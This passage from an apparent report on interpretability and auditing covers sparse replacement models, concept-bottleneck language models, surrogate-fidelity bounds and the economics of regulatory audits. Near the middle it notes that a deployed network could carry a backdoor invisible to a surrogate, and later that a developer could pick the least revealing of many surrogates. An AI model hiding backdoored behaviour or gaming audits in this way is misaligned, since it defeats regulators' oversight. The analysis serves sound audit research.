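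The replacement model reuses the original's attention layers, so it shows what information moves between words but not why. The regulator would need another method to answer any question about attention, such as why a lender's model attended to an applicant's postcode.

### Mixture of Decoders

Transcoders lose accuracy partly because so few features are active at once. With 32 active features, the output must be a combination of 32 fixed patterns, whereas the original MLP can combine thousands. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) proposes selecting whole calculations instead of single features. In its method, Mixture of Decoders, the substitute layer contains tens of thousands of "experts", each able to transform all of the layer's hidden activations z.

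For each word, a gate selects K experts and gives expert n a strength a_n. The layer's output is Σ a_n W_nᵀz, where W_n is that expert's matrix of weights. Storing a separate matrix for every expert would be impractical. In the version for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights, the matrices for 21,490 experts would need about 51 billion weights.

To avoid this, all experts share one matrix D, and each expert has its own list of scaling factors c_n, so that W_n = D diag(c_n). The shared matrix and the lists together have about 19 million weights. If none of an expert's scaling factors is zero, its matrix has the same rank as D, so it can produce as wide a range of outputs as D can.

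Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on four models with between 124 million and 3 billion weights. For any number of active units, replacing the original MLP with a Mixture of Decoders raised the model's loss less than replacing it with a transcoder. The Mixture of Decoders also did better than skip transcoders, which add a direct connection from the layer's input to its output and have slightly more weights. Its reconstruction errors were up to ten times smaller.

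Across 34 tasks, the experts were about as good as transcoder features at detecting known concepts, such as the topic of a news article. When the researchers strengthened individual experts, the effects on the generated text were also about as coherent as those from strengthening transcoder features. This suggests that the extra accuracy didn't make the experts less specialised.

However, an expert's label is less informative than a feature's. An auditor might learn that an expert is active in sports news, but the expert still applies a full matrix to dense activations, so understanding what it contributes to a particular answer would take further work. The researchers expect the method to succeed in larger models, but they have not tested it on any with more than 3 billion weights.

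### Making attention sparse after training

Transcoders and Mixture of Decoders simplify the MLPs, whereas Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) simplify attention in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They continue training an existing model until attention no longer connects most words to most earlier words. Each possible connection between two words has a gate, which is open with a probability that depends on the activations at both words. A closed gate removes the connection completely.

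The training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to the model's loss staying at or below a chosen target. It increases the pressure to remove connections while the loss is below the target and reduces that pressure when the loss rises above it. A further penalty on divergence from the original model helps keep the behaviour the same.

GPT-2 had an original loss of 3.48 and a target of 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, had an original loss of 2.25 and a target of 2.29. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, with only 0.22% and 0.44% of attention connections active, respectively. An added loss of 0.04 means the typical probability given to the correct next word falls by about 4%, for example from 0.50 to 0.48.

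The remaining connections were easier to trace. On a task that involved copying a sequence of letters, explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer took 61 attention heads in the original model but only 9 in the sparse version. Across several tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. When the researchers combined the method with cross-layer transcoders on the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for most of the link from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

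Draye and colleagues modify the model instead of training a separate one, so a developer could deploy the sparse version and let the regulator inspect the same weights. The deployed model would then resemble models that are interpretable by design, though its MLPs would still be dense. If the developer kept the original in service to avoid the small loss in accuracy, the sparse version would be a surrogate, and the developer would have to show how closely its behaviour matched the original's.

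### Comparing the reported values

| Source | Method | Model | Reported fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Weight-sparse model with bridges | Four-layer code model | Two interventions changed the dense model's output in the predicted direction |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Cross-layer transcoder | 18-layer model | 50% top-choice agreement on selected words; 11.5% reconstruction error |
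| Ameisen and colleagues | Cross-layer transcoder | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% reconstruction error |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Local replacement model with error terms | Anthropic models | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after an intervention |
| Oldfield and colleagues | Mixture of Decoders | Four models, 124 million to 3 billion weights | Lower added loss than transcoders at every level of sparsity tested |
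| Draye and colleagues | Sparse attention | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Added loss of about 0.02 |
| Draye and colleagues | Sparse attention | OLMo-7B, 7 billion weights | Added loss of about 0.04 |

These scores can't be used to rank the methods, because the methods replace different amounts of the model and the researchers used different measures and texts. The sparse-attention models add little loss partly because they keep the original model's MLPs. A stand-in with low average loss can also differ greatly from the original on rare inputs, which limits what a regulator can conclude from any of these scores.

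Draye and colleagues found it too expensive to train cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B, so they used only GPT-2 for that part of their work. They noted that the largest openly available one was for a model with about 2 billion weights. Anthropic's work on Haiku shows that a developer can apply the method to a commercial model, but an outside auditor might not be able to afford to train a second transcoder to check the developer's.

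### How much of a sparse model people can read

Small circuits for 20 chosen tasks don't show that the rest of a sparse model is readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a large sample of text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. One rule for a sparse code model was that the current word is "import" or "from".

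They then tested each rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. Suppose the model's loss is 2.340 with the weight and 2.350 without it. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.341, the rule recovers 90% of the weight's effect. A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only there recovered at least 75% of the effect, and restoring the weight only in the rest of the text recovered no more than 25%.

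Many rules passed on the text they were based on but failed on new text. The researchers tested each rule on ten more samples and counted 15.0% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model as robustly interpretable, and 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. The figure was 1.5% for a dense model trained on the same stories and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, another small dense model. The dense models had scored 13.2% and 12.0% on the original text, so most of their apparent interpretability came from rules that fitted one sample.

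Sparse training therefore made individual weights much easier to describe, but most of the nonzero ones still had no short description that passed the test. Weights with a large effect on predictions passed more often, at a rate of about a quarter in the sparse models. The descriptions were rules that could refer only to nearby words, so they might miss the clear purpose of a weight that responds to a person's name or to being inside an open string. Pass rates also differed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the sparse models always had higher rates.

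Even a successful rule describes when a weight matters without explaining what the weight does. One neuron in the sparse code model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate rules for numbers of one, two or three digits and similar cases. An auditor could learn from these rules which numbers activate the neuron, but would still have to trace its outgoing connections to learn how the model uses those numbers.

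## Using one interpretable model and varying what each audience sees

A developer can deploy a model people can read and vary only how much of it each audience sees, so it doesn't have to show that two versions match. The hypothetical lender would decide on applications with a short set of rules, show the regulator all of them, and give each unsuccessful applicant a brief reason. The regulator would still have to confirm that the lender actually uses those rules, but it wouldn't need evidence that a surrogate imitates a different model. How much performance the developer gives up depends on the task, and differs greatly between loan decisions and language models.

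### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that developers should build an interpretable model when they can, rather than explain a black-box model after the fact. Such an explanation is a separate, simpler account, so it can be wrong about what the model does. She considers two popular explanation tools untrustworthy: LIME, which approximates the model around a single decision, and SHAP, which estimates how much each input mattered.

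Rudin's claim that a readable model can match a black box covers tabular data, the kind kept in spreadsheets. The outcome being predicted is usually uncertain, such as whether a borrower will default. In 2018, FICO, Google and several universities ran a competition to predict defaults. The organisers didn't think an interpretable model could be accurate, so they told entrants to build a black box and explain it. According to Rudin, newer algorithms have since produced models that fit on an index card and match deep learning on the same data.

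Rudin therefore wants regulators to forbid black-box models in high-stakes decisions unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable one. The rule would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. Regulators would have to decide how hard a lender must search for such a model before claiming that none exists, and how close in accuracy two models must be to count as equal.

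*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) compares a set of rules with two much harder-to-read methods that combine many decision trees. The table gives the share of correct predictions on new cases.

| Credit data | Applicants | Rule set | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 10,459 | 71.3% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 75.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% |
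| Kaggle loan approvals | 480 | 84.4% | 80.2% | 83.3% |

The researchers tested on a fifth of each dataset, so the rule set's lead over gradient boosting on the Kaggle data amounts to one applicant out of 96. On the FICO data, gradient boosting correctly classified about 36 more people out of 2,092. These results support Rudin's claim for credit data, though they come from her own group, and a large lender might not consider the 1.7-percentage-point gap on the FICO data negligible.

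### A true reason that reveals little

A lender's explanations of a readable model's decisions can help a competitor copy the model, because each one reveals how the model treats every applicant who fits the description. Zhong and colleagues designed a method called Faithful Defense to limit this.

The method works on decision sets, which are lists of rules with one or more conditions each. The model refuses an applicant who meets every condition of at least one rule. An explanation is faithful if it includes every condition of a rule that the applicant meets (f_r ⊆ e, where f_r is the set of conditions in the rule and e is the set in the explanation). It may also include other conditions that the applicant meets.

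In the paper's example, the model refuses anyone with an income below 5K. The lender could tell a 19-year-old that the reason was "income below 5K and age at most 20", which is true in that the model refuses everyone who fits that description. The lender could even split the rule in two, with one rule for people aged 20 or under and another for everyone older. No decision would change, and the explanation would be one of the model's actual rules.

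Suppose 200 of the lender's past applicants earned less than 5K, and only 12 of them were 20 or younger. A competitor who saw the original rule would learn how the model treats all 200. From the longer description, the competitor would learn this only for the 12, and wouldn't know what would happen to a 40-year-old with the same income.

The lender chooses a limit, l, on the number of added conditions. The software looks for the additions that leave the fewest past applicants fitting the description. A simple version repeatedly adds whichever condition excludes the most people until it reaches the limit, usually in less than 0.1 seconds. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the lender reuses it so that further queries don't expose more of the rule. Raising l makes explanations less revealing but longer. The lender could even list the applicant's whole credit history and disclose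 almost nothing about anyone else.

This definition of faithfulness is narrow. The 19-year-old could reasonably conclude that her age counted against her, wait two years and then be surprised by another refusal. She might also wrongly suspect age discrimination. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that other reasons for the refusal may exist, but she still wouldn't know that her age was irrelevant. They don't intend the method to show people how to get a different decision, partly because that would reveal which variables the model uses.

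### Trying to copy the model

To test the method, Zhong and colleagues simulated attackers who could send the lender 2,000 queries. Some attackers chose random applications outside the groups covered by earlier explanations. Others used an algorithm to pick informative cases, or slightly changed the variables that appeared most often in explanations. After every 50 answers, each attacker trained a new copy of the model. The attackers predicted a refusal for anyone who fitted a known explanation and used the copy for everyone else.

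With a limit of three added conditions, the explanations covered fewer of the refused applicants than either the full rule or explanations with randomly chosen additions. This held for all three datasets and every kind of attacker. On the FICO and German data, the attackers' copies usually matched the lender's model less well, even after 2,000 queries. The benefit was less clear on the small Kaggle dataset. In some tests, attackers did about as badly as they would have with no explanations.

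LIME's explanations wrongly implied a refusal for 19.8% of approved applicants in the FICO data, 15.7% in the German data and 3.3% in the Kaggle data. Faithful Defense made no such errors, but attackers can exploit explanations that are always true. In some tests, attackers learned slightly more from Faithful Defense than from LIME after about 1,000 queries.

The method only slows copying. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough queries can imitate a model from its decisions alone.

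### What the regulator would see

Faithful Defense controls what applicants learn, but the lender could still give a regulator the complete rule set. Suppose the lender has a second rule that refuses people who have at least two late payments and live in certain postcodes.

| Applicant | Rule that applied | Reason given to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 19, income 4K | Income below 5K | Income below 5K and age at most 20 |
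| Aged 45, income 4K, unemployed | Income below 5K | Income below 5K and no job |
| Aged 30, three late payments, listed postcode | Two or more late payments and a listed postcode | Two or more late payments, a listed postcode and savings below 5K |

The first two applicants receive different reasons, but the regulator can see that the same rule applied to both. The third applicant can't tell whether the postcode was decisive or merely an addition, like the savings. The regulator knows that the postcode was decisive and, if it has the data, can count how many people in each ethnic group the rule affects. It can also find rules that haven't yet applied to anyone, work out the decision for any invented applicant, and check that every letter contains all the conditions of a rule that applied.

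Full disclosure has exposed faults before. Rudin describes how a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to release the source code of software for analysing mixed DNA samples. The release raised concerns about the accuracy of the software, which eventually went out of use. The lender's rule set would be easier to check than source code, but it wouldn't show whether the lender had recorded applicants' incomes correctly.

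### Concepts inside a language model

Rudin accepts that generating language benefits from very complex models, so a model that fits on an index card won't work for a chatbot. One alternative is to make a single stage of the model readable. Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its design.

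An ordinary language model turns its final activations, h, directly into a logit for each word. Steerling first passes them through a "concept module", which splits them into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ combines known concepts. The company fixed a list of 33,732 before training, each with a name and a description.
- û combines about 100,000 further concepts that the model forms during training without labels.
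- ε is whatever the concepts leave out.

The last step is linear, so each word's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from known concepts, unlabelled concepts and the remainder. If a customer-service chatbot gives the word "refund" a logit of 5.0, for example, 2.5 might come from known concepts such as consumer rights, 1.9 from unlabelled concepts and 0.6 from the remainder. The chatbot's owner could show customers only the answer, or the answer with its top few concepts, and give a regulator the whole breakdown.

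To create the list of concepts, the company had a language model tag 44 million passages, then grouped the tags and named the groups. In a small study, people rated how well names for 34 of the concepts fit the words associated with them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

An auditor can test a concept in Steerling by strengthening it and watching the output. In the company's tests on 72 concepts, this raised an AI judge's score for the concept's presence in the text from 0.03 to 1.07 out of 2. After further training that included such changes, the score was 1.25. Steerling can also retrieve training passages similar to its answer, although similarity doesn't prove that those passages influenced the answer.

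### What the concepts leave unexplained

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, December 2025) described a module that had no ε and so forced every prediction through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried leaving ε out but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it. Since ε is by definition the remainder, the three parts always add up to the original activations. Their model can therefore still use information outside the concepts, though training discourages this, partly by randomly removing ε.

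After instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, the concepts accounted for about 89% of the total size of the contributions to each word. That figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of an answer a regulator could put into words. A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender.

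The layers before the module are as hard to read as those of any other Transformer. A regulator could see that consumer rights contributed to "refund", but not how the model determined that consumer rights were relevant. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable.

### The measured cost in performance

The cleanest way to measure the module's effect on performance is to train the same network with and without it. Ismail and colleagues did this at three sizes and found nearly identical learning curves on five benchmarks. They describe interpretability as a "fixed tax", meaning a small overhead that doesn't grow with the model. Madsen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after varying the computing power a thousandfold. The module makes up about 89% of the weights in a network with 10 million weights, but only 4% in Steerling.

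That overhead handicaps the smallest concept models, which makes the design appear to improve faster with size than it does. Madsen and colleagues allowed for this when they used the small models to predict Steerling's loss. They predicted 2.61, but the actual loss was somewhat worse, at 2.72.

Comparisons with other companies' models are harder to interpret. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. The others used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap may come from less training, the concept module or both. After instruction tuning, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a partly different set of six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five of the other models. The paper's headline claim is that Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers, which fits the first comparison much better than the second.

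All these measurements come from Guide Labs, the company that built the model. It has released both the base and the instruction-tuned versions, so outsiders can repeat the tests.

### Readable checkpoints instead of a readable model

Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that making a language model readable throughout would reduce its capacity. The argument rests on superposition. A model whose activations have d dimensions can store a number of concepts that grows exponentially with d if the concepts may overlap slightly. If every direction must have a single meaning, the number grows only in proportion to d. Under that restriction, the two-neuron network that stored three facts about a loan applicant would have to drop a fact or add a neuron.

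A developer could make up for this with a larger network, but weight-sparse models are expensive to run, which suggests that this approach can be too. The objection is weaker for Steerling, which has far more concepts than dimensions and lets the concepts overlap.

As a compromise, Yang proposes readable checkpoints, which are points within the calculation where the model would express its intermediate result in terms people understand. Changing that result would change the later steps. The rest of the network could stay opaque. For example, a model handling a refund request could show the amount it is about to pay, and the company could correct that amount before the model acts.

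Yang wants several checkpoints, because a single layer of concepts shows only one stage of a calculation and can't reveal which step caused a bad answer. By that standard, Steerling's one module near the output isn't enough. But Yang gives no experimental evidence, and admits that nobody knows how to build a system of symbols broad enough for a general-purpose language model. Most existing models of this kind have a small neural component and work only on a specific task.

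### Distance from the frontier

Steerling's training took about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, most of them in a 21-day run on 320 A100 chips. Even the small open models in the company's comparison used up to 16 times as much computation. The instruction-tuned Steerling answered 44.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%, and solved 10.4% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark. Madsen and colleagues expect the concept module to make up less than 1% of a frontier model's weights and consider an interpretable model at that scale feasible, but they are extrapolating from models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

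## What an interpretable version can show about the deployed one

Readable language models are still far less capable than frontier models, so an auditor of an advanced model would probably have to study a surrogate and work out which findings also apply to the deployed version. If the auditor knows how often the two versions disagree, they can calculate a limit on how far a rate measured on one can be from the rate on the other. That limit is much less useful for ruling out a fault or explaining a decision.

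### From a disagreement rate to a bound

Suppose the hypothetical lender's surrogate and its deployed network make different decisions on a share e of applications from a stated distribution, such as last year's applicants. Let r_A be the share of applications on which the surrogate makes a bad decision, and r_D the share for the deployed network. Wherever the two versions make the same decision, it is either bad in both or acceptable in both. Only the disagreements can make the rates differ, so

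|r_D − r_A| ≤ e.

If e is 1% and the surrogate approves 70% of applicants, the deployed network approves between 69% and 71%, a range accurate enough for many purposes.

The same e is nearly useless for rare harms. If the surrogate makes a bad decision in 0.1% of cases, the deployed rate may be anywhere from 0 to 1.1%. Out of a million applications, the surrogate makes 1,000 bad decisions, and the versions disagree on 10,000. The deployed network might avoid all 1,000 bad decisions, or make all of them and 10,000 more. To show that the deployed network's rate is no higher than 0.2%, the lender would need to reduce e to 0.1%, so disagreements would have to be as rare as the surrogate's bad decisions.

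A low overall disagreement rate, e, can also hide large differences for a small group. If e is 1%, and all the disagreements fall within a minority group that makes up 2% of applicants, the versions disagree on half of that group. The surrogate could approve 70% of its members while the deployed network approves 20%. A regulator concerned about discrimination therefore needs to measure e separately for each group, and again when the applicants change, as they might in a recession.

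The auditor can narrow the range by examining the disagreements. The deployed rate equals r_A, plus the share of cases in which only the deployed decision is bad, minus the share in which only the surrogate's is. Suppose people review 300 randomly chosen disagreements and find no bad decision by the deployed network. With 95% confidence, the deployed network's decision is bad in at most about 1% of all disagreements. Since disagreements are 1% of applications, these bad decisions add at most about 0.01 percentage points to the deployed rate, and its upper limit falls from 1.1% to 0.11%. Collecting 300 disagreements takes about 30,000 applications, but software can compare the decisions. The reviewers must be able to recognise a bad decision, which is harder for a subtle security flaw than for a misread income.

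### Small differences in long answers

A loan decision has two possible values, but a chatbot's answer may be 500 tokens long. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Suppose a surrogate chooses the same next token as the original 99% of the time when both have the same text so far. If disagreements are independent, the two models will produce the same 500-token answer only about 0.7% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰). For 99% of answers to match, they could disagree on only about one token in 50,000.

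Token disagreements between the two versions are unlikely to be independent, so the auditor should compare complete answers instead of using the token agreement rate to calculate how many match. At 99% agreement, a 500-token answer contains five disagreements on average. If every answer contained exactly five, none would match, but if all the disagreements fell within 1% of the answers, the other 99% would match.

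Exact agreement may also be too strict a test. "We can't refund this order because it is over 30 days old" and "This order is over 30 days old, so we can't refund it" have the same meaning. A model that picks words at random won't give identical answers from one run to the next. The auditor can instead compare the property that matters, such as whether the answer grants the refund or contains working attack code. The bound still holds if e is the share of prompts on which the versions differ in that property, which can't exceed the share on which their wording differs. But a person or another model has to judge each answer, and their mistakes add to the uncertainty.

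For models whose answers vary at random, the auditor can replace e with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The shopkeeper's chatbot recommended accounting packages A, B and C with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, while its cautious surrogate recommended them with probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. The distance is half of 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05, or 0.15, so the frequency of any recommendation can differ by at most 15 percentage points, as it does for B.

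Researchers who build surrogates often report KL divergence instead. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). The cautious surrogate's divergence of about 0.05 gives a limit of about 16 percentage points, close to the true distance. Divergence adds up over an answer, so an average of only 0.0001 per token comes to 0.05 over 500 tokens and gives the same limit. A surrogate can therefore have a very low divergence per token and still put almost no limit on the deployed model's rate of a rare harm.

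### Four kinds of claim

How much fidelity an auditor needs depends on the claim.

| Claim about the deployed version | What the surrogate contributes | What the auditor must recheck on the deployed version |
|---|---|---|
| A defect exists | Inputs that are likely to trigger it | Whether those inputs trigger it |
| No defect exists | Places to look, but no assurance unless the versions match on every relevant input | Almost everything, by direct tests and inspection of the internals |
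| An average rate holds | An estimate that is accurate to within e | The value of e on current inputs, and for each group of interest |
| A given mechanism causes the behaviour | A hypothesis about the steps | Whether changing the corresponding step changes the output as predicted |

Claims that no defect exists are the hardest to transfer. Suppose the surrogate is a points table that doesn't include the applicant's postcode. The regulator can be certain of this from reading the table, but the deployed network could still use postcodes in the 1% of cases where the two disagree. The network could also contain a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the data the lender used to build the surrogate. The surrogate could not have learned that hidden behaviour, even if it matched the network on a million ordinary applications.

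### A defect that transferred

An auditor needs only one good lead from the interpretable version to show that a defect exists. If the deployed version fails the same test, it no longer matters how closely the two versions match. Gao and colleagues found such a lead in the bracket-counting circuit of their weight-sparse code model. The circuit averages an opening-bracket signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers could predict which inputs would cause the model to make mistakes.

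One prediction was that stray opening brackets in a comment before a flat list would raise the average. A flat list with one bracket among ten words and symbols has an average of 0.1. Adding a comment of the same length with three stray brackets would raise the average to 4/20, or 0.2, the same as for a nested list with two brackets among ten words and symbols. After such a comment, the model closed a flat list with two brackets instead of one.

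The other prediction was failure on very long nested lists, and dense models of similar ability also failed on them. In the sparse model, the errors varied with the strength of the averaged signal. In a separate comparison, the sparse and dense models mostly did poorly at predicting the same tokens, which makes the shared weakness less surprising.

The lead was useful even though nobody had measured e between the sparse and dense models. An auditor could likewise use a surrogate of unknown fidelity to find inputs to try on the public service. A false lead would waste a few queries. However, this is one successful transfer, on a simple task and between small models, so it doesn't show what share of leads would transfer to a large commercial model.

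### Equal accuracy with different decisions

Developers often argue that one model can stand in for another by showing that both are equally accurate. In *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, Kim (2026) tested this argument on image classifiers using "lottery tickets", which are sparse networks found inside dense ones that can reach about the same accuracy when trained by themselves. Kim asked whether a lottery ticket could replace the dense network without any change to the system around it.

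The surrounding system in the experiments was a confidence gate, which accepted the classifier's label when the classifier was confident enough and otherwise sent the image to a person. Kim set the threshold so that roughly the 10% of images on which the dense model was least confident would go to review, then replaced it with the sparse model without changing the threshold.

In one test, the dense model was 94.53% accurate, and the lottery ticket, with 80% of the weights removed, was 94.39% accurate. Their labels differed for 4.8% of images, but the gate's accept-or-review decision differed for 8.5%. Seven methods of producing a sparse network came within 1.5 percentage points of the dense model's accuracy but changed between 6.9% and 10.0% of the gate's decisions. In another test, the sparse model was slightly more accurate than the original, at 97.94% against 97.49%, but 9.7% of the gate's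 decisions still changed.

The gate's decision can change even if the label stays the same. If the threshold is 0.90 and the confidence in "cat" falls from 0.91 to 0.89, the label is still "cat" but the image now goes to a reviewer. Kim proves that for any share between 0 and 1, there is a model that gives the same label as the original on every input and changes exactly that share of the gate's decisions. Agreement on labels therefore doesn't limit how many decisions change.

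Confidence scores can limit how often the surrogate and the original reach different decisions. For any margin ε, the share of decisions that differ is at most the share of inputs scoring within ε of the cutoff plus the share whose scores differ between the two versions by more than ε. If 6% of loan applications score within 0.02 of the cutoff, and the two versions' scores differ by more than 0.02 on another 3%, the versions can disagree on at most 9% of decisions. An auditor can lower this limit by checking whether the versions agree on the borderline cases.

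In the disagreement bound, e therefore has to refer to the final decision. Using the 4.8% label disagreement would have understated how much the system's behaviour changed. A general fidelity score may not help. Kim also tried choosing the sparse network whose behaviour was closest to the dense model's over a range of measures. The overall distance fell from 0.784 to 0.701, but the share of changed decisions stayed at 8.5%.

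Kim doesn't claim that sparsity alone caused the changes, or that they were harmful. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, so the number of reviews may stay the same while the reviewers see different images. The lottery tickets learned from labelled images and were not trained to copy the dense model's confidence. A surrogate trained to copy it might do better, but the lender would have to show that it did.

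### The same answer by another route

Even if two versions always gave the same outputs, they could compute them differently. Gao and colleagues believe that one of their sparse models uses two steps to track whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. First, one part of the network copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. Later, another part finds the place marked with that name and copies the type from there.

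A dense model could give the same answers by storing the last type mentioned. An auditor could check for this shortcut with a program containing two variables of different types, where it would fail. If the outputs fit both explanations, the auditor would need white-box access to block the copying step in the dense model and see whether it then got the variable's type wrong. Bridges between sparse and dense models allow this kind of test.

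The mechanism matters most when the regulator wants to predict decisions on cases unlike those tested. If the lender's two versions refuse the same people, but one relies on debt and the other on postcode, their decisions will start to differ when people with low debt move into the listed postcodes.

### Regulating through a simplified explanation

A regulator can sometimes control a complicated model using a summary that leaves out most of its behaviour. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) treats this as a delegation problem, in which a lender builds the model and a regulator with different goals sets limits on it. The regulator might care more than the lender about equal treatment or losses in a recession.

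The regulator can't process the whole prediction function f. It sees only an explanation, which is the linear regression that best fits f's predictions using a few chosen variables. The regulator can require that regression to have particular coefficients. In the version of the model that Blattner and colleagues solve, the lender wants to minimise its squared prediction error, and the regulator knows how applicants' characteristics relate to repayment. Only the complexity of f is then hidden from the regulator.

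Under these assumptions, the lender deploys

f(x) = x_S′β_P + r(x),

where x_S contains the explained variables, β_P is the set of coefficients the regulator requires, and r(x) is the rest of the lender's preferred model. The regulator therefore controls what the explanation covers, and the lender keeps its own choice for everything else.

The researchers illustrate this with past defaults and home-equity credit lines, loans secured on a house. Such a credit line is a sign of creditworthiness in good times and of risk in a recession. Suppose the lender subtracts 0.20 from an applicant's score for a past default and adds 0.06 for a credit line, while a regulator worried about a recession would rather subtract 0.04 for the credit line. An explanation in terms of past defaults lets the regulator change the 0.20 and lower everyone's score, but the lender will still add 0.06 for a credit line.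 An explanation in terms of credit lines would let the regulator change the 0.06.

Most explanation tools use the variables that best describe a model's average behaviour. Blattner and colleagues call such explanations "agnostic" and recommend "targeted" ones, built on the variables most closely related to the conflict between regulator and lender. They compared the two using credit records and a lender that trained a large set of decision trees on more than 500 variables and over 200,000 borrowers. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. The gap fell to 0.9 points with an agnostic explanation and close to zero with a targeted one, and the model still predicted risk well. Restricting the lender to a simple regression reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made its predictions considerably worse.

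In their theory, requiring a fully transparent model is best only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in simple terms than the difference between what the regulator and the lender want. This usually means the conflict is very large or a simple model loses little accuracy. Rudin would argue that the loss is often small. The experiment doesn't settle whether it is, because a regression on a few variables is weaker than the best readable models.

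An auditor can accept a surrogate with poor overall fidelity if it is accurate about the harm that concerns the regulator. For this to work, the regulator must know in advance which harm to look for, so the method gives no protection against an unexpected one. The explanation must also come from the model in service, since the lender could otherwise satisfy the regulator with coefficients from a different model.

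A regulator that punished bad results without looking at an explanation of the model would sometimes punish bad luck. In a 2021 draft, Blattner and colleagues add that even a lender that shares the regulator's aims might then refuse every risky applicant to avoid punishment, including many who would have repaid.

### How audits change what firms build

So far, the lender's only choice has been what to predict, but it can also choose how easy its model is to understand. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model that choice. A firm picks a level of explainability, x, and a probability, p, that its algorithm does nothing wrong. The regulator audits with probability m, an audit detects misconduct with probability η(x), and the fine is F. The firm minimises

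C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) · m · η(x) · F.

C(x) is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be. Ψ(x, p) is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises because the firm can find its own mistakes more easily. The last term is the expected fine. The regulator weighs the cost of audits against the harm they prevent.

If explainability helps the auditor as well as the firm, it lowers some of the firm's costs but raises its expected fine. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 10%, the regulator audits half of all firms, and the fine is $100 million. If an audit of an opaque algorithm detects misconduct 30% of the time, the expected fine is $1.5 million. If a readable version raises detection to 80% and nothing else changes, the expected fine is $4 million. The firm will then make its algorithm readable only if doing so saves more than $2.5 million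 in other costs.

When explainability doesn't affect detection, audits always encourage firms to invest in it. When explainability greatly improves detection but saves the firm little, firms may make their algorithms more opaque than they would without audits. Lambin and Raizonville (2025) warn in the published version, *From Black Box to Glass Box*, that audits may then encourage the spread of black-box algorithms. If the regulator can't detect anything in the natural version of the technology, firms invest in neither explainability nor compliance.

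Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can increase or reduce explainability. If explainability has no effect on whether audits detect noncompliance, disclosure always increases explainability, because the regulator expects firms with explainable algorithms to be more compliant and audits them less. But if audits of these firms succeed more often, the regulator may instead focus on them, which Lambin and Raizonville call "regulatory opportunism". This discourages explainability when fines are small and when explainable algorithms help the auditor much more than the firm.

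One proposed remedy is a legal minimum for explainability, though regulators would first have to agree on how to measure it. A regulator could also commit to not singling out firms with interpretable models. If firms had to prove their innocence, they would have a stronger reason to make their models interpretable, since opacity would no longer protect them.

The model is theoretical and uses no data on how firms have responded to audits. It also assumes that audits never accuse an innocent firm, and that the firm and the regulator see the same algorithm with the same level of explainability. That last assumption need not hold when a developer supplies a separate surrogate, because the developer could study the deployed model with its best tools and give the regulator something less revealing.

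The disagreement bound shows how many bad decisions such a developer could hide. Suppose the deployed model makes bad decisions in 0.8% of cases. A surrogate could agree with it 99% of the time and make none of them, if the disagreements included every bad decision. A developer could train 20 surrogates with similar fidelity and submit the one that made the fewest bad decisions, without falsifying any result. The regulator could make this harder by training the surrogate itself, or by fixing the training method in advance and asking to see every surrogate the developer produced.

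## Testing whether two versions compute the same function

The rate at which an audit version disagrees with the deployed one limits what a regulator can conclude, so someone has to measure that rate or prove an upper bound on it. For small networks, software can sometimes prove that two versions agree on every input in a region. For large language models, auditors have to run both versions on a sample of inputs and compare the answers.

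### Four grades of equivalence

A claim that two versions are equivalent can mean several things, which differ greatly in strength.

| Grade | What must be true | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | The outputs are the same for every possible input | Mathematical proof |
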